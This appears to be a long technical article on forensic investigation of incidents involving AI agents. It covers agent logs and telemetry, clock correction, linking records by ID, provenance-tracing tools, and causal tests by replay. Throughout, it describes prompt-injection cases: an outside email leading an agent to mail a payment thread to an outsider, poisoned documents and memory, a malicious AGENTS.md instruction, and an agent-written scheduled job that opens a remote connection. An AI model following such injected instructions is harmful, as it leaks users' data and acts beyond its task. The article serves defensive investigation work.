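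A reasoning trace is most useful as a lead. If an email or a note comes up in the trace, the investigator can look for it in the tool results and check when the agent read it. Anyone who quotes the trace should state whether it is the full text or a provider's summary.

### Agents that leave fewer records

OpenClaw's files are unusually helpful compared with AutoGen's. *Forensic Analysis of Artifacts from Microsoft's Multi-Agent LLM Platform AutoGen* (Walker, Gharaibeh and colleagues, 2024) describes tests of AutoGen on a Windows virtual machine with two agents. One agent worked on each task, and the other replaced the human in the conversation after the opening message. The researchers gave them three small tasks, stopped each after the agents had exchanged three messages, and examined the disk, memory and network traffic.

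The disk showed that AutoGen was installed and when. The network traffic showed connections to OpenAI's servers, but encryption hid the contents. Memory sometimes held the model's responses. The human's opening message was in the script that started the program, but beyond that the researchers couldn't reliably tell a person's prompts from an agent's. With this evidence, an investigator could show that an agent was on the machine but would struggle to show what it did.

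*With or Without Logs* (Satter, Salmon and colleagues, 2026) presents MCPRecon, a newer program that recovers more from memory when an agent reaches its tools through MCP. MCP messages have a standard format, so MCPRecon can search a snapshot of memory for them, discard fragments that only look similar, and match each request to its response by ID. It can recover a call's arguments and output even if somebody has deleted the logs. It can also recover the server's tool descriptions, which OpenClaw doesn't keep in full.

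MCP messages don't have to include a time, so MCPRecon orders them by request ID. For the clerk's agent, this might show that a send call came after the agent opened an email, but not that it happened at 09:14. If the response included a Message-ID, the investigator could look up the time in the mail log. The method needs a snapshot of memory taken before the messages disappear, and its results can't be trusted if an intruder controls the core of the operating system.

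Other agents keep several files that are easy to confuse. The security company Intrinsec found that OpenAI's coding agent Codex has a history file with the user's prompts, their times and session IDs, but none of the model's responses, and that Claude Code has a similar prompt history. An investigator who mistakes one of these files for the full transcript could conclude that the agent did nothing. But the prompt history is useful for checking the transcript, because a user message that appears only in the transcript may not have come from the user.

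If the model runs on the user's own computer, the records may be split between the program that runs the model and the one the user types into. *LangurTrace* (Jeong, Lee and Park, 2025) distinguishes the two and identifies chat records and uploaded files among the traces that such applications leave. An investigator should examine both programs, particularly because no outside model provider will have another copy.

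### What a hosted agent logs

When an agent runs on a provider's servers, the customer usually can't copy the disk or memory. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) argues that an investigation depends mainly on what the investigator can access, and secondarily on the type of AI system. A hosted agent may produce as many records as OpenClaw, but the customer has only those the provider chooses to share.

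Azure SRE Agent, which investigates faults in an organisation's cloud systems, automatically logs events in the customer's own monitoring account. Microsoft's *Audit Agent Actions* lists nine types of these events.

| Event type | What it records |
|---|---|
| AgentToolExecution | Each tool call, with its input and output |
| AgentAzCliExecution | Azure commands that the agent ran |
| ModelGeneration | Each request to a model, with the model's name and the amount of text in and out |
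| AgentResponse | Replies to the user |
| ApprovalDecision | A person's approval or rejection of a proposed action |
| AgentExecution | The start and end of an agent session |
| MetaAgent | Decisions about how to route and coordinate work |
| AgentHandoff | Transfers of work from one agent to another |
| IncidentActivitySnapshot | The progress of each fault, and whether the agent worked autonomously or under review |

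An investigator reads the tool events much as they would read OpenClaw's transcript. Each call has a start event and an end event that share a CallId, and only the end event includes the output. A TraceId links everything that happened in response to one request, and a ThreadId identifies the conversation. With these IDs, the investigator doesn't have to match entries by time. The approval events are especially valuable because they record a human decision.

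None of Microsoft's descriptions of the nine types mentions the user's message, although Microsoft says the types form a full trail from that message to the agent's response. For ModelGeneration, it lists fields for the length of the input and output but not for their text. An investigator should check a real export before assuming the records show what the user asked for or what the model was given.

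An investigator can also easily miss these events. The log page's default query searches a different table and covers only the past day, so an investigator has to change the table and the time range to find last week's tool calls. Changes to the agent itself, such as its deletion, are in a separate Azure log.

Many other products follow OpenTelemetry, an open standard for the data that software produces about its own activity. It divides that activity into spans, each recording one operation, such as a request to a model or a tool call. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* sets out which details a span for an AI system should include.

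The conventions recommend recording the tool's name and, if available, the call's ID. The call's arguments and result are optional, as are the user's messages, the model's replies and the developer's instructions. By default, software that follows the conventions shouldn't record the messages, replies or instructions, because they are often large and sensitive. If the clerk's agent used these defaults, its telemetry could show a send call at 09:14 but not the recipient or the attachment. The mail log could supply those details, but the telemetry wouldn't show who or what directed the agent.

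For busy systems, the conventions suggest keeping the text in a separate store and putting only a reference to it in the span. The investigator should ask whether such a store exists and how long it keeps its contents, since the reference is useless once the text is gone. Some software also shortens long messages, so the record of an email could be missing the hidden instruction.

These conventions are still changing. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that the project moved them to a separate repository in June and had not made an official release there by 21 August. OpenTelemetry also says existing software should keep using its older version by default. Two products in the same company may therefore use different names for the same field, and a search for the new name can miss every call recorded under the old one.

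## Joining the records into one chain of actions

The mail log, the connector's records and the agent's transcript each cover part of an incident. To trace the path from an outsider's email to a leaked document, an investigator has to match the entries in one record to those in another. The obvious method is to merge the records into one list sorted by time. The program that Gruber and Hilgert published does this for the files on an OpenClaw machine, but the investigator still has to add the mail service's log, which comes from a computer with a different clock. Agents often make several calls within a minute, so a clock error of a few seconds can lead the investigator to pair the wrong entries.

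### A constructed case

In a constructed case, separate from the accounts clerk's, a user runs an agent on a work computer and has given it permission to read and send mail. An email arrives from outside the company. When the user later asks for a summary of the inbox, the agent reads the email and sends a thread about a payment to an outside address. The mail server's clock is right, but the clock on the agent's computer is 40 seconds slow.

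| Event | Mail-server time | Time in the agent's log |
|---|---|---|
| An outside email arrives | 09:02:10 | No entry |
| The user sends an unrelated message by hand | 09:13:52 | No entry |
| The user asks for an inbox summary | 09:14:05 | 09:13:25 |
| The agent reads the outside email | 09:14:20 | 09:13:40 |
| The agent calls the send-mail tool | 09:14:31 | 09:13:51 |
| The payment thread leaves for an outside address | 09:14:32 | No entry |

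An investigator who doesn't know about the slow clock finds the send call at 09:13:51 in the agent's log and looks for a message that left around then. The user's unrelated message left one second later and the payment thread left 41 seconds later, so the unrelated message looks like the match. The investigator would report that the agent had sent something harmless. Finding no other send call to explain the payment thread, the investigator would probably also blame the user for sending it by hand.

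Matching the records by message ID prevents this mistake. The mail service returned an ID when it accepted the agent's message, and the harness saved it in the call's result. Only one message in the mail service's records has that ID, and it is in the payment thread. This match doesn't depend on either clock.

### Correcting the clocks

The investigator still needs accurate times for events that have no shared ID, such as the user's request. *Was the clock correct?* (Vanini, Hargreaves and colleagues, 2024) describes how to measure a computer's clock error from the evidence on it. The method uses "time anchors", records that contain both a time from the computer's own clock and one from a reliable outside clock. The clock skew is the outside time minus the computer's time.

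A reply from a mail service can serve as a time anchor if the harness saved its headers. *Occasionally emails sent via Graph API are not delivered* (Lukasz, 2023), a post on Microsoft's question forum, includes a reply whose headers give the server's date and time to the second. Suppose the agent's computer logged the reply to the send call at 09:13:52, and the header gave the time as 09:14:32. The computer's clock was then 40 seconds behind the server's, so the investigator adds 40 seconds to every time in the agent's log.

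That figure is approximate because the server could have recorded its time at any point between the agent's call at 09:13:51 and the reply at 09:13:52, both on the agent's clock. The skew is therefore 40 to 41 seconds, or 39 to 42 if both computers drop fractions of a second.

According to *SoK* (Heinzl and Nissl, 2026), a review of how intrusion detection systems handle time, timestamps from two clocks show which event came first only if they differ by more than the sum of the clocks' maximum errors. If the corrected agent times are accurate to within two seconds and the mail server's to within one, their timestamps must differ by more than three seconds. The email's arrival at 09:02:10 and the agent's reading of it at 09:14:20 meet this requirement. The send call at 09:14:31 and the outgoing message's departure at 09:14:32 don't, so the clocks alone can't show that the call came first.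 The investigator knows the order because the call's result contains the ID of the message that left.

Events on the same computer are easier to order because a constant clock error shifts all their timestamps equally. Whether the clock was 40 seconds or four hours slow, the timestamps still show that the agent read the email before it called the send-mail tool, as long as nobody reset the clock in between.

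Checking the computer's clock today isn't enough, because the computer may have corrected it since the incident. Most computers now set their clocks automatically, but not all are accurate. Buchholz and Tjaden (2007) checked about 8,000 web servers, and according to Heinzl and Nissl, only about 74% were within 10 seconds of a reference clock. That share is probably higher now, but in the constructed case, even a 10-second error would leave an investigator unsure of the order of the last two events.

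An anchor also applies only to the moment when the computer made it. Vanini and colleagues give the example of a file that appears to have been opened at 10:02, between two nearby anchors. If somebody had set the clock back five hours, the file could really have been opened at 15:02 and still appear between the anchors. They therefore also recommend looking for "time anomalies", such as a system log entry for a clock change or a photo numbered 003 with an earlier time than photo 002. Each entry in an OpenClaw transcript records its parent, so an entry with an earlier time than its parent suggests that the clock went backwards.

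An email can also set limits on the skew, since the agent can't read an email before it arrives. In the constructed case this helps very little, because it only shows that the agent's clock was less than 11 minutes 30 seconds fast. If the email had arrived at 09:14:00, the agent's log would appear to show the agent reading it 20 seconds before it arrived, and the investigator would know that the clocks disagreed.

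Before correcting any timestamps, the investigator should find out what each one means. Heinzl and Nissl distinguish when an event happened from when its record reached the log collection system. If a laptop was offline for an hour, its records could reach the central store an hour late even though their event times were accurate. Applying a clock correction to the arrival times would then make the timeline less accurate.

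Vanini and colleagues leave out cases in which somebody edited the timestamps afterwards. Heinzl and Nissl point out that an intruder who changes a whole series of timestamps consistently may leave no anomaly to find. A timeline without anomalies therefore isn't evidence that the records are genuine.

### Matching by identifier

Whether a send call returns a message ID depends on the mail service. A successful Gmail send call returns the message as an object, according to Google's *Method* reference page, and Google's *REST Resource* page lists an ID that never changes among the object's fields. This ID is Gmail's own and differs from the Message-ID in the email's headers, so the investigator may have to open the message to match the two.

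Microsoft's equivalent call, sendMail, returns the code "202 Accepted" with an empty reply body, according to Microsoft, so even a complete transcript of an agent that sends mail this way may have no message ID. The code means only that Microsoft has accepted the request, not that it has finished processing it, so a successful call isn't enough to show that a message was sent. Lukasz asked for help because some messages had received this reply and then left no trace in the mail system's log.

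Some agents write a draft first and send it in a separate step. Microsoft's call for creating a draft returns the message as an object, so these agents leave an ID behind. But an Outlook item's ordinary ID changes when the item moves to another folder, unless the program asked for immutable IDs. A draft normally moves to the Sent Items folder when it is sent, so a search for its old ID might find nothing. If the saved object includes the Message-ID, it is better to search for that. Microsoft's IDs are also case-sensitive, and many spreadsheet lookups ignore case, so a lookup can match the wrong ID.

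Without a message ID, the investigator's next best option is the request ID in the reply's headers. Microsoft's Graph activity log also records request IDs, so an organisation that was exporting the log can match the agent's call to Microsoft's record of it. A match shows that Microsoft received the call, but the investigator still has to connect the call to a message.

The call's arguments can help link it to other records. In the constructed case, the recipient and subject in the agent's send call would match the payment thread and not the user's unrelated message. The combination of recipient, subject and attachment is often distinctive, but matching on it can fail if the agent sent the same email twice, or if a malicious connector changed the recipients, as postmark-mcp did.

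Investigators should match records by time only as a last resort. An investigator who has to do this should correct the clocks first, then list every message within the margin of error instead of choosing the nearest. If the user had sent another message by hand at 09:14:33, even a perfect correction would leave two candidates.

### Marking each link as recorded or inferred

A finished chain can make every step look equally certain. To avoid this, the investigator should mark each link as recorded, if the connection appears in a record, or inferred, if the investigator had to supply it. In the constructed case, suppose the email's text is the only part of the agent's surviving input that contains the outside address.

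| Link | Basis | Status |
|---|---|---|
| The email that arrived at 09:02:10 is the one the agent read | The same Message-ID in the delivery trace and the read call's result | Recorded |
| The user's request started the run in which the agent sent mail | Entries linked by ID in the transcript | Recorded |
| The email led the agent to send the thread | The address appears only in the email | Inferred |
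| The agent's call sent the payment thread | The ID in the call's result belongs to the payment thread | Recorded |
| The person who wrote the email obtained the thread | The thread went to the address given in the email | Inferred |

People will argue about the two inferred links. The link in the third row would be weaker if a stored note also contained the address, or if part of the agent's input was missing. The one in the last row is based on the assumption that whoever wrote the email controls the address.

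Heinzl and Nissl found the same pattern in an example where an attacker reads a password on one computer, uses it to log in to another and then sends data out. The logs recorded each event but didn't establish that the stolen password was the one used to log in, that the theft came before the login, or that the data had come from the first computer. A table of the individual events would have looked complete even with these links missing.

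For each link, Heinzl and Nissl suggest keeping the identifiers of the records, the reasoning that connects them and the assumptions behind it, so that someone else can check the conclusion. None of the systems they reviewed produces this automatically. A spreadsheet with one row per link would be enough for most investigations.

A record can be false, for example because someone forged a transcript entry. In 28 of the 38 papers on newer detection systems that Heinzl and Nissl checked, the designers nevertheless trusted the stored evidence or put tampering outside their scope. An investigator should therefore note who produced each record. The link between the send call and the payment thread is strong because two records from different systems support it, whereas the link from the user's request depends on the harness alone.

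If the investigator concludes from an empty approval log that the user didn't approve the message, they should state next to that conclusion that they assumed the log was complete for that period.

### Working back to the entry point

A timeline shows the order of events but not how they are connected. In the constructed case, the timeline includes the user's unrelated message between the arrival of the email and the request for a summary, although that message had no part in what followed. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of methods for tracing evidence through agents, explains that logs are enough to show the order of events, but analysing how they depended on each other requires a graph.

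Samuel King and Peter Chen introduced this approach in 2003 with BackTracker, a tool for investigating break-ins. BackTracker starts a graph with something suspicious, such as a modified file, and reads the log of the computer's activity from the latest event to the earliest. It adds an event only if the event could have affected something already in the graph and happened early enough to do so.

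In the constructed case, an investigator can do much the same by hand. The message ID links the thread that was sent out to the send call. That call depends on what the model had received by then, including the user's request and the outside email. The email's Message-ID links it to the delivery at 09:02:10. The investigator can exclude the user's unrelated message because nothing connects it to the agent. The email had been in the mailbox for 12 minutes, but its text entered the agent's system only when the connector returned it at 09:14:20, so that read call is the entry point.

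This method works less well with language models, because anything in a model's input could have affected its output. If the agent had read 30 emails before sending the thread, all 30 would stay in the graph. Working back therefore gives the investigator a list of possible causes, which the address in the email helps to narrow. A separate test is needed to establish whether the thread would have gone out without the email, or without the agent.

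### From the transcript to the program's code

A developer who has to fix the agent may need to know more than that it read a document. *Backtracking Agent Applications Security Incidents* (Cai, Kim and Liu, 2026) presents Origin, a tool that finds the function call in the program's code that first brought in the malicious content. If the program logged that call's inputs, the user can find out which file to remove. Otherwise, the developers know where to add logging.

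Transcripts and code describe the same work at different levels of detail. Cai and colleagues give an example involving GPT-Researcher, an open-source program that writes research reports from web pages and stored documents. A user complained that one report contained false information. The log recorded the user's question, the research plan, the web pages visited and the requests to the model provider. The analyst could use the log to rule out invented content and manipulated web pages, so the remaining explanation was a poisoned document in the knowledge base. But the log didn't record which function had loaded the document.

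The analyst then turned to the code, which contained 1,895 function calls that could have brought in untrusted content. The analyst found the statements that had printed the log's messages and discarded calls on code paths that never led to them, which left 1,518 candidates. Cai and colleagues estimate that checking them all by hand would take hours. The right one was called "loader.load()", and the analyst could not tell from that name whether it read a web page, a settings file or the knowledge base.

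Origin builds a graph with two layers. The lower layer contains the program's variables, with a link wherever data could pass from one to another. The upper layer contains its functions, grouped by whether they receive input, plan and act, recall stored information, assemble the text for the model or do none of these. Origin connects each function to the variables it uses. The developers label a small share of the functions, between 2.4% and 8.9% in the tests, according to whether they use outside sources or the program's own stores. Origin uses a set of rules to classify the rest.

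The analyst can then search by what the agent did and trace the results to the code. For GPT-Researcher, the analyst first searched for functions through which stored information could reach the model's input and then an action. Origin returned 135 functions. The false information was in a PDF, so the analyst looked for a function that writes PDFs. Three functions appeared to load documents, and the analyst chose the one for local files because the user kept the knowledge base on a local disk. A second search for paths between the PDF-writing function and the local file loader returned four, including the one the poisoned document had taken.

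Cai and colleagues tested Origin on eight attack incidents in five applications. In each incident, the analyst ended up with a single candidate, which was correct. The first searches reduced the part of the graph that needed inspection by 64% to 94%. The researchers also gave three existing code-analysis tools the correct entry points, and the tools confirmed them in one of 24 attempts.

These results are promising, but they come from the researchers' own use of the tool. The analyst has to recognise relevant functions from their names, and someone new to the code might choose the wrong ones. Origin's sorting of functions was also less accurate than its final answers, with precision and recall between 0.70 and 0.88.

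A path in the code shows where data could have gone, so it is an inferred link until a log confirms that the data went that way. The clearest example is an attack on Quivr, a chat assistant with a memory. An attacker's message had poisoned the memory, and another user later received a false answer. Origin found one path for each conversation, and the analyst joined them because both used the same table of chat history. The analyst also reasoned that the attacker had probably used the chat window, since altering the database directly would have been difficult. This inference is sensible, but a record of the attacker's message would be much better evidence.

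Origin analyses programs in which the code determines the order of the steps, and Cai and colleagues say most existing agent applications are of this kind. It doesn't cover agents whose model chooses the next step at run time, such as OpenClaw. When the model chooses, the code alone usually can't show which tool brought in the malicious content. SWE-agent, a coding agent that runs its model in a loop, was an exception in the tests. It fetched the malicious text before the loop and made the harmful change after it, so Origin could still trace the connection. Origin wouldn't help with the agent in the constructed case, which chose its own calls.

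For such agents, the software has to record the connections as the agent works. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) describes a system for restricting agents, which records these connections. It builds a graph of the user's request and every tool call, with links that show where each argument came from. In the constructed case, one link would run from the read call to the recipient's address in the send call, so the investigator wouldn't have to infer the address's source from matching text.

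*Agent-Sentry* also counts how many untrusted sources in a row led to a value. The count would be one if the address was in the email, and two if the email contained only a web link and the agent found the address on the linked page. If a value's stated source doesn't match anything in the graph, the system treats it as hostile. These links show where a value came from, but not why the model made the call. If the email had said "send the payment thread to our usual contact" and the agent had taken the address from the user's contacts, the address would trace back to the contacts, not the email.

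### Actions that outlive the agent

Suppose the agent in the constructed case had written a script and scheduled it to send the thread at 02:00 the next morning. By then the agent might no longer be running. The operating system's scheduler would start the script, so the computer's process records would link the script to the scheduler rather than to the agent. The agent's transcript would also have no entries close to 02:00.

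An investigator can sometimes make the connection by hand. The transcript should contain the call that wrote the script, including the script's location and text. If the scheduler's entry points to the same location and the file there still has the same contents, the agent very probably created the job. The connection is harder to make if someone has since edited or deleted the file.

*AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that records the connection as it happens. The tool uses eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small monitoring programs inside the kernel, the core of the operating system. It reads the agent's messages to the model just before encryption and the replies just after decryption, and gives each new prompt its own number, called a chain ID. It requires no changes to the agent's code.

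The chain ID then works as a label. When a labelled process starts another process, the new one inherits the label. When a labelled process writes a file, AgentLoupe attaches the label to the file, and any process that later opens or runs the file inherits it too. If the scheduler runs the agent's script at 02:00, the script therefore still has the chain ID of the prompt that led to it. Labels can also pass through network connections.

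Without limits, the labels would soon spread to everything, so AgentLoupe starts a new chain for each independent prompt and records a reference to the earlier chain. If a user starts a new session and the agent reads a file from an old session, the investigator can see that the old session may have influenced the new one without treating them as a single event.

Bao and colleagues used AgentLoupe in two case studies. In the first, an agent installed an hourly scheduled job that later gave an outsider control of the computer through a network connection. AgentLoupe made 165 log entries and linked the connection back to the exchange with the model that had produced the script. In the second, an agent wrote a malicious instruction into AGENTS.md, a file that coding agents read for guidance. In a later session, an agent followed the instruction after an ordinary request from the user. AgentLoupe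 made 126 log entries and linked the two sessions through the file.

A language model then analysed the linked records and reported both attacks at threat level 5, with a confidence of 0.95 for the scheduled job and 0.90 for the poisoned file. The researchers had set up both attacks, and the scores are the model's own confidence, not detection rates. Bao and colleagues acknowledge they haven't measured how often AgentLoupe adds false links or misses real ones. They also argue AgentSight, an earlier tool that relies on process records and closeness in time, would have missed both connections. This follows from how AgentSight works, but they say direct comparisons on such attacks are still needed.

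The researchers measured how much AgentLoupe slowed Claude Code on three tasks, averaging five runs of each. Examining a code repository took 4.5% longer, writing a program 8.0% and compiling one 7.7%. With label tracking turned off, the slowdown was 3.1% at most. These slowdowns seem acceptable on a computer where an agent can create scheduled jobs, although a firm would have to install AgentLoupe before the incident.

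AgentLoupe also stores every prompt and response it captures, so its database needs the same protection as the agent's transcripts. It keeps the labels in the kernel's memory, and restarting the computer would presumably clear them. If so, a script that the agent wrote before a restart could run afterward without a label. The database would still show that the agent had written the script, so the investigator could match the file by location and contents.

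Investigators can't use the labels to trace an action into a cloud service. If the agent creates a forwarding rule in the mailbox or a scheduled workflow on a provider's servers, the rule or workflow runs on computers that AgentLoupe doesn't monitor. The investigator then has to find the ID that the service returned when the agent created it, and search the service's own log for that ID.

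## Testing whether the agent was a required step

The records in the constructed case show that the agent read an outside email at 09:14:20 and sent the payment thread to an outside address 11 seconds later. They don't show whether the thread would have leaked without the agent. That question can matter in court because liability requires the defendant to be the factual, or "but-for", cause of the injury, as *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) explains.

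### The but-for test

In the but-for test, an investigator imagines that one event didn't happen, keeps the other circumstances the same, and works out whether the harm would still have occurred. If it wouldn't have, the event was a required step.

An agent can be present during an incident, or even contribute to it, without being required. It contributed if something it did helped cause the harm. If the user had already decided to forward the thread and asked the agent only to find it, the agent contributed but wasn't required, because the user would have found the thread by hand a minute later.

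A required action also needn't be sufficient to cause the harm by itself. *Causes and Explanations* (Halpern and Pearl, 2008) gives the example of two arsonists who each drop a lit match in a dry forest. If either match alone would burn down the forest, each is sufficient and neither is required. If the forest burns only when both matches are lit, each is required but not sufficient. Likewise, if an agent emails an encrypted file and the user separately sends the password, the disclosure requires both actions.

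Many events can pass the but-for test. In the constructed case, the thread would have stayed in the mailbox if any one of these had been missing: the agent's send call, the user's request for a summary, or the permission to send mail. Calling the agent "required" doesn't make it the main cause or the only one. Readers may decide for themselves which cause was the main one. In the experiments in *Human Attribution of Causality*, participants preferred to assign causality and blame to a human rather than an AI, even when both had performed the same action.

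### Drawing the available routes

An investigator can apply the test by drawing every route by which the thread could have reached the outsider. The agent is required if every available route from the entry point to the harm passes through it. In the constructed case, the email's text enters through the read call, the model produces the send call, and the mail service delivers the thread. Without the agent, no route connects the email to the outside address, so the agent was required.

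Now suppose the mail log shows that, the week before, an intruder created an inbox rule that forwards any incoming message about payments to the same outside address. The agent's message set off an alert, and an administrator switched the rule off at 09:17. At 09:20 a colleague's reply arrived, quoting the whole thread, which the rule would otherwise have forwarded.

Without the agent, there would have been no alert, and the outsider would have received the thread at 09:20. The rule provides a path that doesn't pass through the agent, so the agent was no longer a required step. An investigator who drew only the paths from the outside email would miss this, because the rule has nothing to do with that email. The drawing also has to include paths that start elsewhere.

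The investigator should also check who created each alternative route. If the agent had created the rule in an earlier session, both routes would depend on the agent, so the agent would be required even though the 09:14 send call wouldn't be.

A route also counts as an alternative only if the thread would have been sent that way. The user could have forwarded the thread by hand at any time, but this doesn't count unless something suggests the user would have done it. An unsent draft addressed to the outsider would be good evidence.

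### Why the agent still caused the disclosure

The agent's message carried the thread out, so it would be odd to conclude that the agent didn't cause the disclosure. This is a case of preemption, which *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) describes as a situation in which either of two routes could have produced the outcome, but only one operated and the other was prevented from operating.

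*A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) uses a well-known example in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it. Billy's aim is just as good, so the bottle would have shattered without Suzy's throw, yet most people would say her throw broke it.

Halpern and Pearl explain this with actual causation, which concerns the causes of one particular event. In Halpern's 2015 version, the investigator changes the suspected cause but may hold other facts as they actually were. Billy's rock didn't hit the bottle, so the investigator keeps that fact fixed, removes Suzy's throw and finds that the bottle doesn't break. The same method works for the rule.

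| Situation | Agent sends the thread | Rule forwards the thread | Outsider gets the thread |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | Yes | No | Yes |
| Without the agent's message | No | Yes | Yes |
| Without the agent's message, and with the rule's inaction frozen | No | No | No |

The second row is the but-for test, which the agent's message fails. The third row shows that the message was still an actual cause. The rule was not an actual cause, because the outsider gets the thread from the agent whether or not the rule exists, and holding other facts fixed doesn't change that. The definition also requires that both the cause and the harm happened, and that the cause includes nothing superfluous. Without that last requirement, "dropping a cigarette and sneezing" would count as the cause of a fire.

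In the accounts clerk's case, the order was reversed. The rule acted before the agent did, so the rule was the actual cause and the agent's message only delivered another copy.

Whether something counts as an actual cause depends on which facts the investigator treats as possible causes. Halpern and Pearl point out that someone who takes oxygen for granted can't find that it caused a forest fire. Similarly, an investigator who treats the agent's permission to send mail as background can't find that it was a cause of the incident. Halpern and Pearl consider this dependence on the model an advantage, because it lets people argue openly about which model best represents the events.

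Researchers are still revising the definition, and Halpern knows of no convincing way to argue that any version is right. Along with the label, a report should therefore state that the agent sent the thread out in its message and that a rule would have sent it out about six minutes later.

### The time frame and the description of the harm

Whether the agent was required in the case with the rule depends on how the investigator describes the harm.

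| Description of the harm | Was the agent required? |
|---|---|
| The payment thread left the company at 09:14 | Yes |
| The outsider had the thread by 09:18 | Yes |
| The outsider had the thread by noon | No, because the rule would have sent it at 09:20 |
| The outsider learned the supplier's bank details | No, if an earlier leak had already revealed them |

The investigator should decide how to describe the outcome before looking for other routes to it, and should base the description on the consequences. The six minutes were decisive if the outsider used the thread to redirect a payment that the company released at 09:18, but they made no difference if the outsider did nothing with it until the following week. A description such as "the departure of the message with this Message-ID" is too narrow to be useful, because only the agent sent that message and the test would always find that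 the agent was required.

The answer also depends on what other people would have done in the interval. Halpern and Pearl describe two fires approaching a house, which burns down when the first one arrives. If firefighters would have reached the house before the second fire did, the loss depended on the first fire. Similarly, if the administrator had already planned to delete the rule at 09:17 as part of a routine review, the rule wouldn't have been working at 09:20, and the agent would be a required step even with a deadline of noon.

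### Testing the email by replay

The drawing doesn't show whether the outside email led the agent to send the thread. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that nobody can determine this from a transcript alone, because reading can't distinguish a cause from something that just happened alongside it.

In a collection of simulated attacks on agents, about 85% of the successful attacks reached the agent through a response from an outside service. This doesn't show that service responses are riskier than local files, because about 85% of the test tasks that could be classified were designed to deliver the attack that way.

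Asking a language model to find the responsible step has worked poorly. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) reports that the best method on Who&When, a 2025 benchmark, identified the step about 14% of the time. Newer models may do better, but they would still be inferring the answer from the transcript rather than testing it.

To test the email directly by replay, the investigator reruns an isolated copy of the agent several times with the email and several times without it, and compares how often the agent sends the thread. The copy needs stand-in tools that return the saved results and record any attempt to send mail without sending it. Before the first run, the investigator should write down what counts as a recurrence, such as a send call that includes the thread and goes to an outside address. Shah prefers fixed rules like this to asking a model to judge each run, because a model's judgements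 add their own errors.

Everything except the email should stay the same: the model version and its settings, the developer's instructions, the tool descriptions, the stored notes, the user's request and the earlier tool results. It's usually best to start the replay just before the decision being tested. *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026), which uses replay to improve how agents manage their input, explains that rerunning a whole task takes a lot of resources and is hard to interpret, because later steps may diverge for unrelated reasons. In the constructed case, the replay would start right after the read call returned the email.

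If the agent had read the email in an earlier session and written a note about it, the replay would have to start before the agent first read the email. A replay that started later could remove the email but keep the note, which would leave part of the email's effect in place.

Deleting the email also shortens the model's input, which could itself change the agent's behaviour. The investigator can avoid this by substituting a harmless email of the same length. The substitute should appear in the tool result, where the original was, because models treat identical text differently depending on its apparent source. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite experiments in which models explicitly corrected a false claim more often, by 23 to 93 percentage points, when it appeared in a message from a user, tool or memory instead of in the model's own reasoning.

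If two emails contained the same instruction, removing only one might change nothing because the other would still be there, so the investigator should remove them separately and then together. If one email contained the instruction and the other the address, removing either might stop the agent, which would show that both emails were required.

To find out whether the disclosure depended on the agent, the investigator has to remove the agent and keep the email, the mailbox, its rules and any other programs. Removing the email only tests whether the disclosure depended on the email. The investigator usually has to work from records, but a team could also deliver the 09:20 reply to a copy of the mailbox with the rule switched on and see whether the rule forwards the thread. A replay can't show what the user would have done without the agent.

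| What the investigator removes or changes | What the comparison tests |
|---|---|
| The outside email | Whether the agent's decision depended on the email |
| A stored note | Whether the agent's decision depended on the note |
| The agent | Whether the disclosure depended on the agent |
| The model, replaced by another one | Whether the decision depended on that particular model |

### Checking that the replay matches the original

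Restoring identical files isn't enough to reproduce a run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a test environment in which tools sometimes failed at random, and used a fixed program in place of a model. Copies restored from the same state behaved identically to one another in all 24 cases. But they differed from the original run in 9 cases when tools failed 5% of the time and in 20 when they failed 20% of the time.

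The saved files had omitted the program's position in the sequence of random numbers that determined which calls failed. Restoring that position made all 24 match. The differences never changed the final score, and nobody has measured how much they would affect an agent that runs on a model. Still, agreement between copies doesn't prove that they reproduce the original, so an investigator has to compare copies that keep the email with the original transcript.

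An exact match is often impossible when the model runs on a provider's servers. Shah explains that the model's output can vary even at temperature 0, the setting meant to minimise randomness, partly because the calculations depend on how many requests the server is handling at once. Some current models don't let users set the temperature. The investigator therefore has to compare how often the action occurs in each group.

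A single changed result is weak evidence that a step was required, because an unpredictable agent can produce a different result by luck. *CausalFlow* (2026), a method for repairing failed runs, counts a step as responsible if any one of several replacements leads to success. But if the agent sends the thread in 70% of runs, five attempts with a replacement that has no effect would still include at least one run without sending about 83% of the time.

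### How many runs are enough

Suppose the agent sends the thread in 14 of 20 runs with the email and in 0 of 20 with the harmless substitute. The email clearly makes a difference, but the agent might still sometimes send the thread without it. If the true rate without the email were 13.9%, there would still be a 5% chance of seeing no recurrences in 20 runs. This rate is the exact one-sided 95% upper limit, which for zero recurrences in n runs is 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

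| Runs without a recurrence | Upper limit on the true rate |
|---|---|
| 2 | 77.6% |
| 5 | 45.1% |
| 10 | 25.9% |
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% |

About 20 runs of each version are enough to detect an effect this large. An investigator who needs to show that the action is rare without the email should plan for 60 or more runs.

Some runs will be unclear, for example because the agent searches for something the stand-in tools have no saved answer for. A cautious investigator counts these against the conclusion. If 3 of the 20 runs without the email were unclear, counting them as recurrences would raise the upper limit to about 34%.

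The two rates also give a minimum for the probability of necessity, a term from *Probabilities of Causation* (Tian and Pearl, 2013). Here, it is the probability that the agent wouldn't have sent the thread without the email, given that the email was present and the agent sent the thread. If p1 is the rate with the email and p0 the rate without it, the probability of necessity is at least (p1 − p0) / p1. With p1 at 0.7 and p0 at its upper limit of 0.139, the minimum is about 0.80.

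The formula assumes no confounding, meaning that nothing else affecting the agent's decision differs systematically between the two groups. The investigator chooses which runs include the email, so this should be true within the replay. The result applies to the incident only if the replay also matches the original conditions.

The formula gives an exact value instead of a minimum only if we also assume monotonicity, which here means that the email never stops the agent from sending a thread it would otherwise have sent. This assumption is doubtful, since a suspicious email could make an agent more careful.

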